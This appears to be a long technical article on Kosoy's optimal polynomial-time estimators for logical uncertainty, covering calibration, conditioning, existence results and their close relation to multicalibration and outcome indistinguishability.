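The square root is unavoidable. Suppose we answer 0.51 instead of 0.5 for every hard-core bit. The average squared error rises by 0.0001, from 0.25 to 0.2501. But the forecast is too high by 0.01 on average, which is the square root of that increase. A bettor who always sells one ticket therefore earns an average of 0.01 per question.

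The best t can differ at each size, so the rival needs a way to find it. Kosoy rounds t to a power of two and stores the exponent as advice, which takes very few bits. If the standard is negligible error, the rival needs no advice to choose t. When c exceeds 1/k^d at infinitely many sizes for some fixed d, the rival can use t = 1/k^d at every size. The square root of a negligible quantity is also negligible, so the two conditions are equivalent under that standard.

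### Are the estimates calibrated?

The definition requires only a low error, so it isn't obvious that the outputs should be called probabilities. Kosoy therefore checks whether they obey the usual rules of probability.

Corollary 3.1 shows that optimal estimators are approximately calibrated. Take all the questions of size k on which P's output is between a and b, and let α be their share of the distribution. The average answer to these questions is between

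a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α).

The proof again compares P with a rival algorithm. If P's outputs in this group are too high by an average of h, the rival can subtract h from them and leave P's other outputs unchanged. This lowers the average squared error by αh². Since P is optimal, αh² is at most ε, so h is at most √(ε/α). The rival has to store h, so the result assumes that the algorithms may use enough advice to store it.

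With ε = 0.0001, the allowance is 0.02 for a group that makes up a quarter of the questions and 0.1 for one that makes up a hundredth. For a group that makes up a ten-thousandth, the allowance is 1, so the result guarantees nothing about that group.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, but Theorem 3.1 applies the same argument to any group that a fast algorithm can recognise. In the earlier example, a quick check splits the list in two, and the constant forecast of 0.301 is too low by 0.201 on one half. That forecast can't be optimal if the check runs in polynomial time.

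An optimal estimator P is also optimal within every group of this kind, with ε divided by the group's share of the questions. If another estimator beat P by more than that within the group, we could use it there and P everywhere else, and the combination would beat P overall by more than ε.

### When can we add and multiply?

If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. For estimators that meet the orthogonality condition, this takes one line to prove:

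E[(P₁ + P₂ − f₁ − f₂) × S] = E[(P₁ − f₁) × S] + E[(P₂ − f₂) × S].

Both terms on the right are small, so P₁ + P₂ meets the condition for f₁ + f₂. The same argument works for any fixed weighted sum, whether or not the events overlap. Kosoy calls this result trivial, but it would be much harder to see from the squared-error definition. If the estimators are known only to have the lowest error, we must first apply Theorem 2.1, which weakens the error bound to its square root.

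Products are harder. Probabilities multiply when events are independent, but it isn't clear what independence means for the answers to mathematical questions, which aren't random. Informally, f₁ is independent of f₂ if learning f₂(x) doesn't help a fast algorithm estimate f₁(x). Kosoy describes one situation in which this holds but doesn't give a general definition.

In Theorem 3.4, f₁(x) depends only on one part of the question, which a fast algorithm can extract. Given that part, another fast algorithm must draw a random full question that contains it, together with the value of f₂ for that question or an estimate that is right on average. If P₁ and P₂ meet the orthogonality condition for f₁ and f₂, and P₁ depends only on that same part, then P₁ × P₂ meets the condition for f₁ × f₂.

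The proof splits the error of the product into two pieces:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

For the first piece, P₁ is fast to compute, so P₁ × S is an allowed test of P₂. For the second piece, f₂ may be slow to compute, so f₂ × S may not be an allowed test of P₁. However, a tester who sees the relevant part can draw a fresh question containing it and use the value of f₂ that comes with that question. This gives the same average as the true f₂ and requires only fast calculations.

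Two hard-core bits satisfy these conditions. Suppose the questioner draws two separate questions, with answers b₁ and b₂. We can produce a solved example of the second question by picking x and r ourselves, then computing f(x) and the inner product. So 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 is an optimal estimate of "both bits are 1", with an average squared error of 3/16. By addition, the estimate for "at least one bit is 1" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

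Now suppose the second question is a copy of the first. The probability that both bits are 1 is then 1/2, so multiplying the two bits' probabilities would give the wrong answer. Theorem 3.4 doesn't apply, because drawing a full question that contains the first one, along with the value of b₂, would require computing a hard-core bit.

For two independent questions with estimates p and q, addition and multiplication give p + q − 2pq as the estimate for the XOR of the answers. Yao's XOR lemma uses the same arithmetic, and Kosoy thinks the connection is worth investigating. But applying Theorem 3.4 repeatedly covers only a fixed number of questions, while the number in Yao's lemma can grow with k.

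Solved examples can also come from advice. The sampler is needed only in the proof, so Kosoy lets its advice be random, for instance a question drawn from the right distribution with its answer attached. When the advice may be as long as the questions, almost every problem has such a sampler. The product rule then holds for two questions drawn separately, even if nobody can generate solved examples of either.

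### Two ways to condition

The usual formula for conditional probability is

Pr[L given M] = Pr[L and M] / Pr[M].

Textbooks normally treat this formula as a definition. With optimal estimators, we can define the left side independently, as the best fast estimate of L when the questioner asks only questions for which M is true. The formula then needs proof, and Kosoy proves it in both directions.

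Theorem 3.3 divides an estimator of "L and M" by an estimator of M, which gives an optimal estimator of L on the restricted questions. The quotient may fall outside the possible range or involve division by zero, so Kosoy replaces any such output with an endpoint of the range. Conversely, Theorem 3.2 multiplies an estimator of M by an estimator of L given M, which gives an optimal estimator of "L and M". Both theorems use the orthogonality condition.

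For example, let M be "at least one of b₁ and b₂ is 1" and let L be "b₁ is 1". The estimate for M is 3/4. L implies M, so the estimate for "L and M" is the same as for L, 1/2, and dividing it by 3/4 gives 2/3. This is the right answer when the questioner discards every question for which both bits are 0, because two of the three remaining combinations have b₁ = 1.

The error allowed on the restricted questions is ε(k) divided by the probability of M. If M is true for one question in a million, the allowed error is a million times larger than ε(k). When ε is negligible, the allowed error is also negligible as long as the probability of M stays above one over some polynomial in k.

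In Theorem 3.2, the estimator of L given M is judged only on questions where M is true, so its outputs on other questions may be meaningless. This causes no problem if a fast algorithm can tell when M is false, because the estimate for M is then close to zero on those questions, and multiplying by it makes the meaningless outputs negligible.

### Does each question have one right estimate?

If two people construct optimal estimators for the same problem, their forecasts should roughly agree. Theorem 5.3 proves this for estimators P and Q that meet the orthogonality condition. Since P − Q is fast to compute, it is an allowed test of both, so

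E[(P − f)(P − Q)] ≈ 0 and E[(Q − f)(P − Q)] ≈ 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives E[(P − Q)²] ≈ 0. The only extra assumption is that nearly all questions have length polynomial in k, so the algorithms have time to read them.

Estimates for a complete set of exclusive answers therefore nearly always sum to nearly 1. Suppose each question has exactly one of nine possible answers, and we have an estimator for each answer. Their sum is an estimator for the constant 1, and so is an algorithm that always prints 1, so the two must nearly agree. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues designed for the Benford test has no comparable guarantee outside irreducible patterns.

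However, the two forecasts agree only on average. If E[(P − Q)²] is 0.0001, they can still differ by more than 0.1 on up to 1% of the questions. An optimal estimator can also give an absurd answer to any particular question and still be optimal, if the question is rare enough.

For the same reason, an optimal estimator can output 1 for a false statement or 0 for a true one, as Kosoy admits in a footnote. Suppose we change the constant estimate of 1/2 for hard-core bits so that it outputs 1 whenever r is all zeros. The inner product is then 0, so the new output is wrong. But this happens on only one question in 2^k, so the average squared error rises by only 0.75 × 2^(−k).

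In ordinary probability theory, someone who gives a statement probability 1 should be willing to bet everything on it. It would be reckless to make that bet because an optimal estimator gave the statement probability 1. A logarithmic score, which imposes a penalty of −ln p for giving probability p to the true outcome, would make the penalty for being certain and wrong infinite. Kosoy says that using this score creates other difficulties and does not cover it in the paper.

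### Suppositions that are false

Conditional estimators can sometimes answer questions such as what would be true if 7 were even, which make no sense in logic because everything follows from a false statement. The estimators are algorithms, so we can run them on a question for which the condition M is false. But the output may not mean anything, because the estimator's accuracy was judged only on questions for which M is true.

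Theorem 5.4 shows that an estimate of f given M is meaningful even where M is false, provided that fast algorithms can't rule M out. Suppose some estimator of M meets the orthogonality condition and never outputs less than some positive number. Then any two estimators of f given M nearly agree on average over all the questions, including those for which M is false.

The proof uses (P − Q)² as a test of R. The orthogonality condition implies that the average of R × (P − Q)² over all questions is almost the same as the average of (P − Q)² with every question where M is false counted as zero. Theorem 5.3 shows that the second average is small, so the first is too. Since R is always at least s, the average of (P − Q)² over all questions is at most a small number divided by s.

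Suppose the questioner adds a random bit c to a hard-core question, reveals c, and asks for the XOR of b and c, supposing that b is 1. If b is 1, the XOR is 1 − c, which a fast algorithm can output. The best estimate of b is always 1/2, so Theorem 5.4 applies with s = 1/2. Any conditional estimator that meets the orthogonality condition must therefore also output a number close to 1 − c on nearly all questions where b is 0, although the true XOR for those questions is c. The value 1 − c is the sensible answer to "what would the XOR be if b were 1?"

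Kosoy mentions Soares and Fallenstein's suggestion that answers to such questions might help resolve paradoxes in decision theory, where an agent may need to consider what would happen if it did something its own program rules out.

The method fails when the supposition is easy to check. If we suppose instead that c is 1, a fast algorithm can detect when this is false, and the best estimate of the supposition's probability is then 0. On those questions, two optimal conditional estimators can give completely different answers. According to MIRI's summary, we can condition on a falsehood only while we lack the computing resources to recognise it as false.

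## When do optimal estimators exist, and what do they cost?

The definition of an optimal estimator doesn't guarantee that one exists. Suppose that on questions of size n, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.20 with n² steps, 0.19 with n³, and 0.185 with n⁴, and that it keeps falling with each higher power. Then for any estimator we choose, a slower one has a lower error, so none is optimal.

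Kosoy avoids this with a time budget K, which can grow while the size n stays fixed. The estimator must run in time polynomial in n and K, and it may improve as K grows, just as the odds on the licence plate improved with each further division.

Strictly speaking, though, the framework can't reproduce the 24%, because a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise primes. Kosoy suggests allowing only NC algorithms, which run very quickly on many processors in parallel, but doesn't develop this version. It would leave uncertainty about whether a number is prime only if no such algorithm can recognise primes.

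### Advice that names the best program

Kosoy's first existence proof, Theorem 5.1, constructs an estimator that is optimal for every distributional problem, if "small error" has a rather weak meaning. For questions of size n, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error among all programs of at most log K bits that run for K steps. The estimator runs this program for K steps. With a budget of about a million steps, the advice is 20 bits long.

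Most of the proof is nearly trivial. If a rival estimator runs in polynomial time and uses a logarithmic amount of advice, its code and advice together form a program whose length also grows only logarithmically. For some polynomial q, a budget of q(n, K) is therefore large enough to include that program among the candidates and let it finish. The best candidate is at least as good as that program, so the estimator with budget q(n, K) does at least as well as the rival with budget K.

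The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the best program, and sometimes no algorithm can find it. Suppose every question of size n asks whether the nth computer program ever stops. "Always say yes" and "always say no" are both very short programs, and at each size one of them makes no errors. The advice must specify a program that makes no errors, so an algorithm that could compute the advice could also determine, for every n, whether the nth program stops, which no algorithm can do.

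Even when the answers are computable, choosing the best program directly means comparing each candidate's outputs with the true answers to possibly exponentially many questions. Kosoy calls these estimators "semi-realistic" because they are fast once someone has supplied the advice.

### Learning from solved examples

Theorem 5.2 removes the need for this advice when a sampler can quickly draw random questions together with their answers, as it can for the hard-core bits.

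Let l be log₂(K + 2), rounded down. The estimator draws l⁴ solved examples, runs every program of at most l bits on each example for K steps, and computes each program's average squared error. It then runs the program with the lowest error on the actual question. If K is 2^20, then l is 20, so there are about 2 million programs and 160,000 examples. The search takes up to 3.5 × 10^17 steps, or about 11 years at a billion steps a second.

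With so many programs, one of them might do well on the examples by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray from its true value, shows that this hardly ever happens. If all answers and outputs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that any of the 2 million measured errors is off by more than 1/l, or 0.05, is less than 10^(−340). The chosen program's true error is therefore almost certainly within 0.1 of the lowest. (This allowance is generous. With 160,000 examples, the gap is below 0.016 at least 99% of the time.)

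The sampler's answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Suppose the true value for some question is 0.3, and the sampler outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The noise adds 0.21 on average to the measured squared error of every program's forecast, so it doesn't change which program is best.

The estimator needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses, so it is uniform if the sampler is. The search doesn't depend on the question, so someone could run it once for each n and K and store the program it selects.

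Kosoy describes the method as a brute-force version of a standard machine-learning method, which chooses the rule with the lowest error on a set of examples. Agnostic PAC learning aims to find a rule nearly as good as the best one in a given class, without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. Here the class contains all short programs, so the method is related to Levin's universal search, which a later section discusses.

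The search takes roughly 2K²l⁴ steps, which is polynomial in K, but K has to be enormous to include useful programs. A K of about 2^20, or one million, only covers programs of up to about 20 bits, and few useful programs are that short. Including a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters long, requires a K of around 2^1000, and the search then takes about 10^614 steps.

### What counts as a small error

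Both arguments so far compare an estimator with a budget of q(n, K) to a rival with a budget of only K. The definition of optimality requires equal budgets, and the estimator's error might fall a great deal as its budget grows from K to q(n, K).

The estimator can't trail a rival often. Squaring K adds 1 to log₂ log₂ K, so budgets from 256 to 65,536 span one unit on this scale, as do budgets from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. Suppose q(n, K) is K², and the estimator's error falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when its budget reaches 4.3 billion. It may then trail a rival by 0.15 for one unit, while K is between 65,536 and 4.3 billion. Because the error can't fall below zero, the gaps over the whole scale add up to at most 0.25. *Optimal predictor schemes*, a forum post that preceded the paper, uses the same kind of argument.

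When q also depends on n, the stretch over which the estimator may trail can be about log log n units long. Kosoy therefore counts an error ε(n, K) as small if

the sum over K = 2, 3, 4, … of ε(n, K) / (K log K) ≤ M × log log p(n)

for some constant M and some polynomial p. The weights 1/(K log K) give each unit of the scale about the same total weight.

Anything computable in quasi-polynomial time therefore counts as certain. A running time is quasi-polynomial if it is at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n. Suppose an exact algorithm takes 2^((log n)³) steps, which is about 10^301 for n = 1,024, and an estimator outputs 1/2 until K is large enough to run the algorithm. The estimator's squared error is 0.25 over about 3 log log n units, which is within the limit. An exact algorithm that takes 2^n steps would not qualify, because the estimator would output 1/2 for log n units, and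 log n outgrows every multiple of log log n.

The same allowance permits an "optimal" estimator to do much worse than its rivals at every budget that is a fixed power of n, so the definition gives no guarantee for a forecaster who has n^100 steps. The comparison in the proofs is more useful in practice. Kosoy's estimators need only a polynomially larger budget to match any particular rival, apart from a gap of about 2/log K and any sampler error in the case of Theorem 5.2.

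### When there is no optimal estimator

Some problems have no uniform optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. Then at every size, either the estimator that always outputs 0 or the one that always outputs 1 has no error. An optimal estimator's error is at most slightly higher than either of theirs, so it must be small at every size, which makes the estimator perfect. Such a problem therefore has no uniform optimal estimator if it has no uniform perfect one.

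Kosoy states the argument in terms of advice. A constant amount of advice is enough to store the answer at each size. There are only finitely many advice strings of a given length, and building any one of them into a rival makes it an ordinary uniform algorithm. A uniform estimator that is optimal against uniform rivals must therefore also be optimal against rivals with constant advice, including the one that outputs the stored answer.

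For this reason, the problem of whether the nth program stops has no uniform optimal estimator. Proposition 5.9 rules out uniform optimal estimators for many computable problems too. It applies when a fast algorithm can draw questions of each size, but no randomized algorithm can work out the answer from the size in quasi-polynomial time. If such a problem had a uniform optimal estimator, we could draw a question of size n, pick a budget K at random with weights 1/(K log K), run the estimator and round its output. This would give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, in quasi-polynomial time.

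These results don't conflict with Theorem 5.2, because a sampler that produced solved examples for such a problem would itself have to compute the answers.

### Why 30.1% is not optimal for one question at a time

The Benford test has one question for each n: whether 3↑^n 3 begins with a 1. If we treat n as the size, the average error over all questions of size n is the error on a single question. A forecast of 0.301 then has a squared error of 0.489 when the answer is yes and 0.091 when it is no, while a constant forecast of 0 has no error when the answer is no. So if the answer is no infinitely often, as everyone expects, 0.301 is not optimal.

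A uniform optimal estimator would have to get nearly all the answers right, which presumably no fast algorithm can do. With one bit of advice for each n, an optimal estimator exists, but it only outputs the answer stored in that bit. So the right forecast in this setting, if one exists, is 0 or 1 rather than 30.1%. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem because they define an irreducible pattern by counting how many of the first m selected sentences are true, instead of measuring the error on each one.

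We can avoid the problem by letting size k stand for all k-bit numbers n and drawing one of them at random. If 30.1% of the answers are yes, a constant forecast of 0.301 now beats "always no". A little advice no longer helps much, because it can store only a few of the 2^(k−1) answers.

Kosoy had already worked with pooled questions in August 2015, in the forum post *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*. It began as a comment on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns*, which suggested that irreducible patterns had a natural counterpart in average-case complexity. In the post, a problem is irreducible with expectation α if every fast yes-or-no test A satisfies

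|E[(f − α) × A]| ≤ a small error,

where A is 1 on the questions it selects and 0 on the others. Theorem 1 of the post proves that a problem is irreducible with expectation α if and only if the constant forecast α is optimal for it.

This condition implies orthogonality, even though orthogonality also covers bettors who vary their stakes. We can replace a bettor who buys Q(x) tickets, with Q(x) between 0 and 1, by a group of yes-or-no bettors who each have a threshold t and buy one ticket whenever Q(x) is above t. Their average purchase over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is Q(x) tickets, so if none of the yes-or-no bettors can make a noticeable profit, neither can the original one.

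The post also shows that a slightly modified version of Garrabrant's definition implies Kosoy's. The modified version allows tests to flip coins and covers a family of time limits. If a test of length |W| selects m of the 2^k strings of length k, the share of true answers among them can differ from α by at most about c × |W| × √(log log m)/√m. The test's average profit is this deviation multiplied by m/2^k, the share of questions it bets on, so it is at most about

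c × |W| × √(log log 2^k) / 2^(k/2).

With k = 40, c = 1 and a test 1,000 bits long, this is about 0.0017, and it shrinks quickly as k grows. Optimal estimators are essentially unique, so any optimal predictor must forecast close to α on such a pattern. This conclusion also requires the pattern to withstand tests that run slightly longer than quasi-polynomial time, because "small error" is defined weakly.

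However, to pass the generalized Benford test, a machine must approach the right probability along each pattern, however rare the pattern is among the sentences of ZFC, while an optimal estimator has to do well only on average. If the questions were drawn from all sentences of a given length, the Benford sentences would make up a vanishing share, and the estimator could give them any probability. Optimality requires a probability of 30.1% only when the Benford sentences are treated as a separate problem.

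Theorem 5.2 doesn't show how to learn the 30.1% either, because it requires solved examples of the same size as the question, and nobody has a fast way to produce them for these numbers. The algorithm A_{L,T} instead learns the frequency from easier sentences earlier in the pattern, which is closer to what a forecaster of unsolved mathematics has to do.

### Translating one problem into another

A reduction should let us use an optimal estimator for one problem, B, to build one for another problem, A. The hard-core bits showed that a fast translation that preserves the answers isn't enough. Kosoy's pseudo-invertible reductions must meet three conditions:

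- The translated question has the same answer as the original, apart from a small average error.
- Given a translated question, a fast algorithm can draw a random original question that leads to it.
- A fast algorithm can compute how much more often each question of B comes up as a translation than in B's own distribution, and this ratio is bounded.

The third condition is stricter than Levin's domination, which allows the ratio to grow polynomially and doesn't require anyone to compute it.

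Suppose an estimator for B meets the orthogonality condition. To answer a question from A, we translate it into a question from B and run this estimator. If some fast test S could make a profit against the result, we could turn S into a test for B. The new test would take a question from B, draw a question from A that translates to it, run S on that question, and multiply the stake by the ratio. Apart from small errors, the new test would make the same average profit against B's estimator, which the orthogonality condition rules out.

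The translation may also be randomized and preserve the answer only on average. The estimator for A then translates the question many times and averages the results. With yes-or-no answers, averaging over 10,000 translations keeps the expected sampling error at or below 0.01.

Theorem 4.4 uses these reductions to construct a complete problem, one that every other problem in its class reduces to. For NP, each question consists of a checking program b, a time limit k, a sampling program a and a string x. The bits of a and b come from coin flips, and x is the output of running a on random bits for k steps. The answer is yes if some certificate of k bits makes b accept x within k steps.

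Every NP problem with a samplable distribution has a checking program and a sampling program. To translate a question x, we attach these two programs to it, padded with random bits. Reversing the translation is easy because the result still contains x.

If the two programs have a total length of 200 bits, the coin flips produce both with probability 2^(−200). The ratio in the third condition is therefore 2^200, or about 10^60. It doesn't grow with the size of the question, so it makes no difference in the limit. But in practice, a bound on the estimator's errors for the complete problem becomes 10^60 times weaker when we apply it to the original problem.

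Under some technical conditions, an optimal estimator for the complete problem would give one for every NP problem with a samplable distribution. The same construction works for problems solvable in exponential time if b is allowed to run for 2^k steps.

### What remains open, and what came next

The paper's main open question is how much advice an optimal estimator for the complete NP problem needs. Theorem 5.1 provides one with logarithmic advice. A uniform estimator, which uses no advice, is unlikely to exist because it would solve, in randomized quasi-polynomial time, every NP problem whose answer depends only on the input's size. Kosoy's results don't settle whether a constant amount of advice is enough.

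In a version of Impagliazzo's Heuristica, a few bits of advice are enough for typical NP questions to have an optimal polynomial-time estimator, because perfect forecasts exist there without any advice. Elsewhere, a few bits may or may not be enough. Impagliazzo's worlds might therefore divide further, into those where such an estimator exists and those where every such estimator can be improved on.

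Kosoy also leaves open how the problems that have optimal estimators relate to known complexity classes, and what happens when memory or parallel computation is limited instead of running time.

The forum post *Optimal predictors and propositional calculus* tried to extend the estimates to compound statements. It considers problems in which two questions can be combined into one whose answer is yes exactly when both answers are. For example, two separate networks placed side by side can be three-coloured exactly when each can. The estimate for the combined question serves as the probability of "x and y", and subtracting it from the estimate for x gives the probability of "x and not y". These probabilities would automatically be coherent, except that a difference can fall below 0 and need correcting. The post argues that they remain approximately coherent after the correction, but leaves the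 search for concrete examples to later work.

Kosoy's paper also suggests a use for optimal estimators in the theory of artificial intelligence. An ideally rational agent maximises its expected utility, but this is usually too hard to compute, so an agent could maximise an optimal estimate of it instead. Kosoy reports further results, left out of the paper, on estimators that forecast quantities depending on the estimators themselves. Such estimators could model players with limited computing time who try to predict one another.

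MIRI announced the paper in December 2016 as a new framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty. A 115-page journal version by Kosoy and Alexander Appel followed in 2020. Kosoy's later research on uncertainty about computations builds instead on infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and judges each action by its worst expected result. Kosoy published a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 and a language for stating hypotheses about computations in 2023.

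## Are optimal estimators the same thing as multicalibrated predictors?

A year after Kosoy's paper, four computer scientists working on fairness published a very similar condition, which they called multicalibration. Their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), uses the example of a lender that predicts who will repay a loan.

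Suppose 30% of the applicants from a neighbourhood would repay, and the lender gives each of them a 0.3 probability of repaying. These forecasts are calibrated. But if a simple rule based on income and past payments picks out a subgroup in which 80% would repay, the lender has treated that subgroup badly and could have known it.

A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. The collection might contain all groups that a small decision tree can pick out or, at the extreme, all that a polynomial-size circuit can recognise. It can't contain every possible group, because "the applicants who later repaid" is also a group, and any forecast below 1 is too low for that group.

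The definition allows an error of α. At most a fraction α of each group may be excluded. Among the remaining members who receive the same forecast, the average true probability must be within α of that forecast.

### Why the corrections must stop

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average forecast be right in every group. The algorithm for it starts by giving everyone a probability of 1/2. It then looks for a group whose average forecast is off by more than α, shifts all the forecasts in that group by the size of the error, and repeats.

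Correcting one group can spoil another, so it isn't obvious that this ever ends. The proof tracks the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. If a group makes up a fraction w of the population and its forecasts are too low by δ on average, adding δ to each of them changes this distance by

w × (δ² − 2δ × δ) = −wδ².

Lowering any forecast above 1 to 1 reduces the distance further. The distance is at most 1/4 at the start and can't fall below zero. If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, there can be at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, that is 1,000, however many groups there are.

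For multicalibration, the algorithm makes the same correction to smaller sets, each containing the members of one group whose forecasts fall in the same narrow interval. If the intervals have width α and the algorithm ignores any set with less than a fraction α² of its group's members, the limit on the number of corrections rises to 1/(4α⁴γ), or 400,000 in the example.

These figures assume the algorithm knows the exact averages. In practice it estimates them from people whose outcomes are known, and each correction affects which sets it checks next. Reusing the same data could therefore make it correct errors that exist only in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data influences the result much. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

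The finished predictor is a list of corrections. If a circuit of s gates can recognise each group, a circuit of s/(α⁴γ) gates, up to a constant factor, can compute the forecasts. This holds even if the true probabilities are extremely hard to compute. Finding a group that needs correcting can still take a long time, because the basic search checks the groups one by one.

### Outcomes that no test can tell from real ones

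In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either the real one or the result of a coin flip that comes up "survived" with the probability the program forecast. The program passes if every test in a given class accepts with nearly the same probability whether the outcome is real or simulated.

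Let P(x) be the forecast for patient x, f(x) the true probability, and A(x, 1) and A(x, 0) the chances that a test accepts after seeing survival or death. The test's two acceptance probabilities differ by

E[(f − P) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))].

If the test accepts only members of some group who survive, this is the group's total forecasting error, so passing all such tests amounts to multiaccuracy.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels that differ in how much of the predictor a test can use. Here s is the size of the tests, ε is the allowed difference, q is the number of queries, and d is the length of a patient's file. The sizes are upper bounds.

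| Level | What the test can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The file and the outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | Also the forecast for that patient | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | Also the forecasts for q patients of its choice | s × q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code access | Also the predictor's code | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

Sample access corresponds to multicalibration, because a test that sees the forecast can look for errors among patients who received the same one.

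The algorithm for all four levels again finds a test that the predictor fails, corrects the predictor and repeats. At the oracle level, each corrected predictor must contain copies of the previous one to answer the test's queries. With ten queries, each correction makes the predictor about ten times as large. With ε = 0.1, there can be 25 corrections, so the predictor can grow by a factor of about 10^25.

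Much of this growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a series of increasingly hard functions, each easy to compute from values of the one before. A test can check the predictor's answers for one function by querying it for values of the previous one. All the tests are fast, but a predictor that passes them has to compute the hardest function. If counting the groups of k mutually linked points in a network of n points takes time n^(Ω(k)), then no fixed polynomial in s and 1/ε bounds the predictor size needed in every case.

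### The same formula, with different limits

Kosoy's orthogonality condition requires that

|E[(P − f) × S(x, P(x))]| ≤ ε

for every polynomial-time test S with bounded outputs. Because S can use the estimator's output P(x), this is the formula for sample access, with S = A(x, 1, P(x)) − A(x, 0, P(x)). Conversely, any S with values between −1 and 1 comes from a test that accepts with probability (1 + S)/2 after a 1 and (1 − S)/2 after a 0. The orthogonality condition is therefore a weighted form of multicalibration with all polynomial-time algorithms as tests. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so it rests on the formulas alone.

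The two theories also interpret their probabilities in similar ways. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, every outcome may already be determined. If half the patients are certain to survive but no efficient test can tell which half, the best forecast for each patient is 1/2, as it is for the hard-core bits. Dwork and colleagues contrast their random model, which imitates a deterministic process, with ordinary pseudorandomness, in which a deterministic process imitates a random one. Kosoy makes much the same point in describing optimal estimators as complementary to pseudorandomness.

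The two differ mainly in how they limit the predictor and its tests. Multicalibration starts with a fixed class of tests, and the predictor may be larger than any of them. With ε = 0.1, it may be about 100 times as large, up to a constant factor. Kosoy's estimator may also run longer than any particular test, but it must withstand even tests that run longer than it does.

The four levels are therefore equivalent in Kosoy's setting if the estimator is deterministic. A polynomial-time test can contain the estimator's code and run it on as many other questions as time allows. Kosoy observes in a footnote that letting the test see P(x) matters only if the estimator uses random bits, since otherwise the test can compute P(x) itself.

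This makes optimal estimators harder to obtain. Multicalibrated predictors exist for every set of true probabilities, but Dwork and colleagues show that, if fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in PSPACE, there are sets of polynomially many fast tests with oracle access that no polynomial-time predictor can pass. It follows that the problem they construct has no uniform, deterministic estimator that meets the orthogonality condition with negligible error, at least if the tests may use a few bits of advice to choose the right test from the set.

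Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give explicit bounds for a chosen α and γ, while Kosoy's ε only has to shrink as the questions grow. Kosoy's bound on the average error in a group is ε divided by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. The smallest sets in the earlier example contain one person in 4,000, and guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.05 in them would require an ε of at most 0.0000125.

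### Splitting a hard problem into coin flips

Multiaccuracy is older than its name. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a regularity lemma for arbitrary functions. For any function g with values between 0 and 1, any class of tests and any ε, there is a function h that satisfies

|E[f × (g − h)]| ≤ ε

for every test f in the class, and that can be computed with about 1/ε² calls to those tests. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that this is exactly multiaccuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the simpler of their two algorithms to the 2009 paper.

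The lemma is named after Endre Szemerédi's theorem that any large, dense network splits into a limited number of parts with random-looking links between them. Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that Szemerédi's theorem corresponds to an even stricter form of multicalibration.

Multicalibration gives a similar split for yes-or-no questions. Casacuberta and colleagues state a theorem that divides the questions into about 1/ε parts. A circuit not much larger than the tests can determine which part a question belongs to. Within each part that isn't too small, the tests can hardly distinguish the true answers from flips of a coin with a fixed bias.

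The theorem therefore splits any problem into a few pieces that are nearly irreducible in the sense of Kosoy's 2015 forum post, though only for tests of a fixed size. It doesn't give a fast way to find the pieces. Casacuberta and colleagues consider only circuits and leave uniform algorithms for future work.

They use the theorem to strengthen Impagliazzo's 1995 result about sets of inputs on which circuits can hardly do better than guess. If 30% of the answers in one part are yes, one such set consists of all the questions with the answer yes and an equal number of the others, chosen at random. This set contains 60% of the part, and half its answers are yes. A circuit that did much better than guess on it could distinguish the questions with the answer yes from the others, which no test can do within the part.

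Unlike Impagliazzo's theorem, this doesn't assume that the problem is hard. If the problem is easy, nearly all the answers within each part are the same, and the hard sets are tiny. If every circuit of suitable size is wrong on at least 25% of questions, the less common answer makes up at least 25% of a part on average. Otherwise a circuit could do better by working out which part a question is in and giving that part's more common answer. The hard sets then contain at least half of all questions. This matches Holenstein's figure, which is the best possible, and is twice what the 2009 lemma gave.

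Casacuberta and colleagues prove a similar result about pseudoentropy. In the part with 30% yes answers, the question determines the answer, so the answer has no entropy once the question is known. But the tests can't distinguish it from the flip of a coin that lands on its likelier side 70% of the time, which has log2(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51 bits of min-entropy, a measure based on the probability of the most likely outcome. The size of the partition grows very quickly with the number of possible answers. A survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), still lists efficient and meaningful calibration for several outcomes as an open problem.

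Recent work often replaces multicalibration with calibrated multiaccuracy, which is easier to achieve. It requires the right average in every group but calibration only over the whole population. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, report that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough to produce hard sets of the best possible size. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* uses it to improve earlier results on pseudoentropy.

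### Predictors smaller than their tests

The 2009 paper also gave examples in which the predictor has to be larger than its tests. For any size, there is a function just complex enough that no predictor of that size correlates with it, but a slightly larger test can compute it. But the function in these examples depends on the size.

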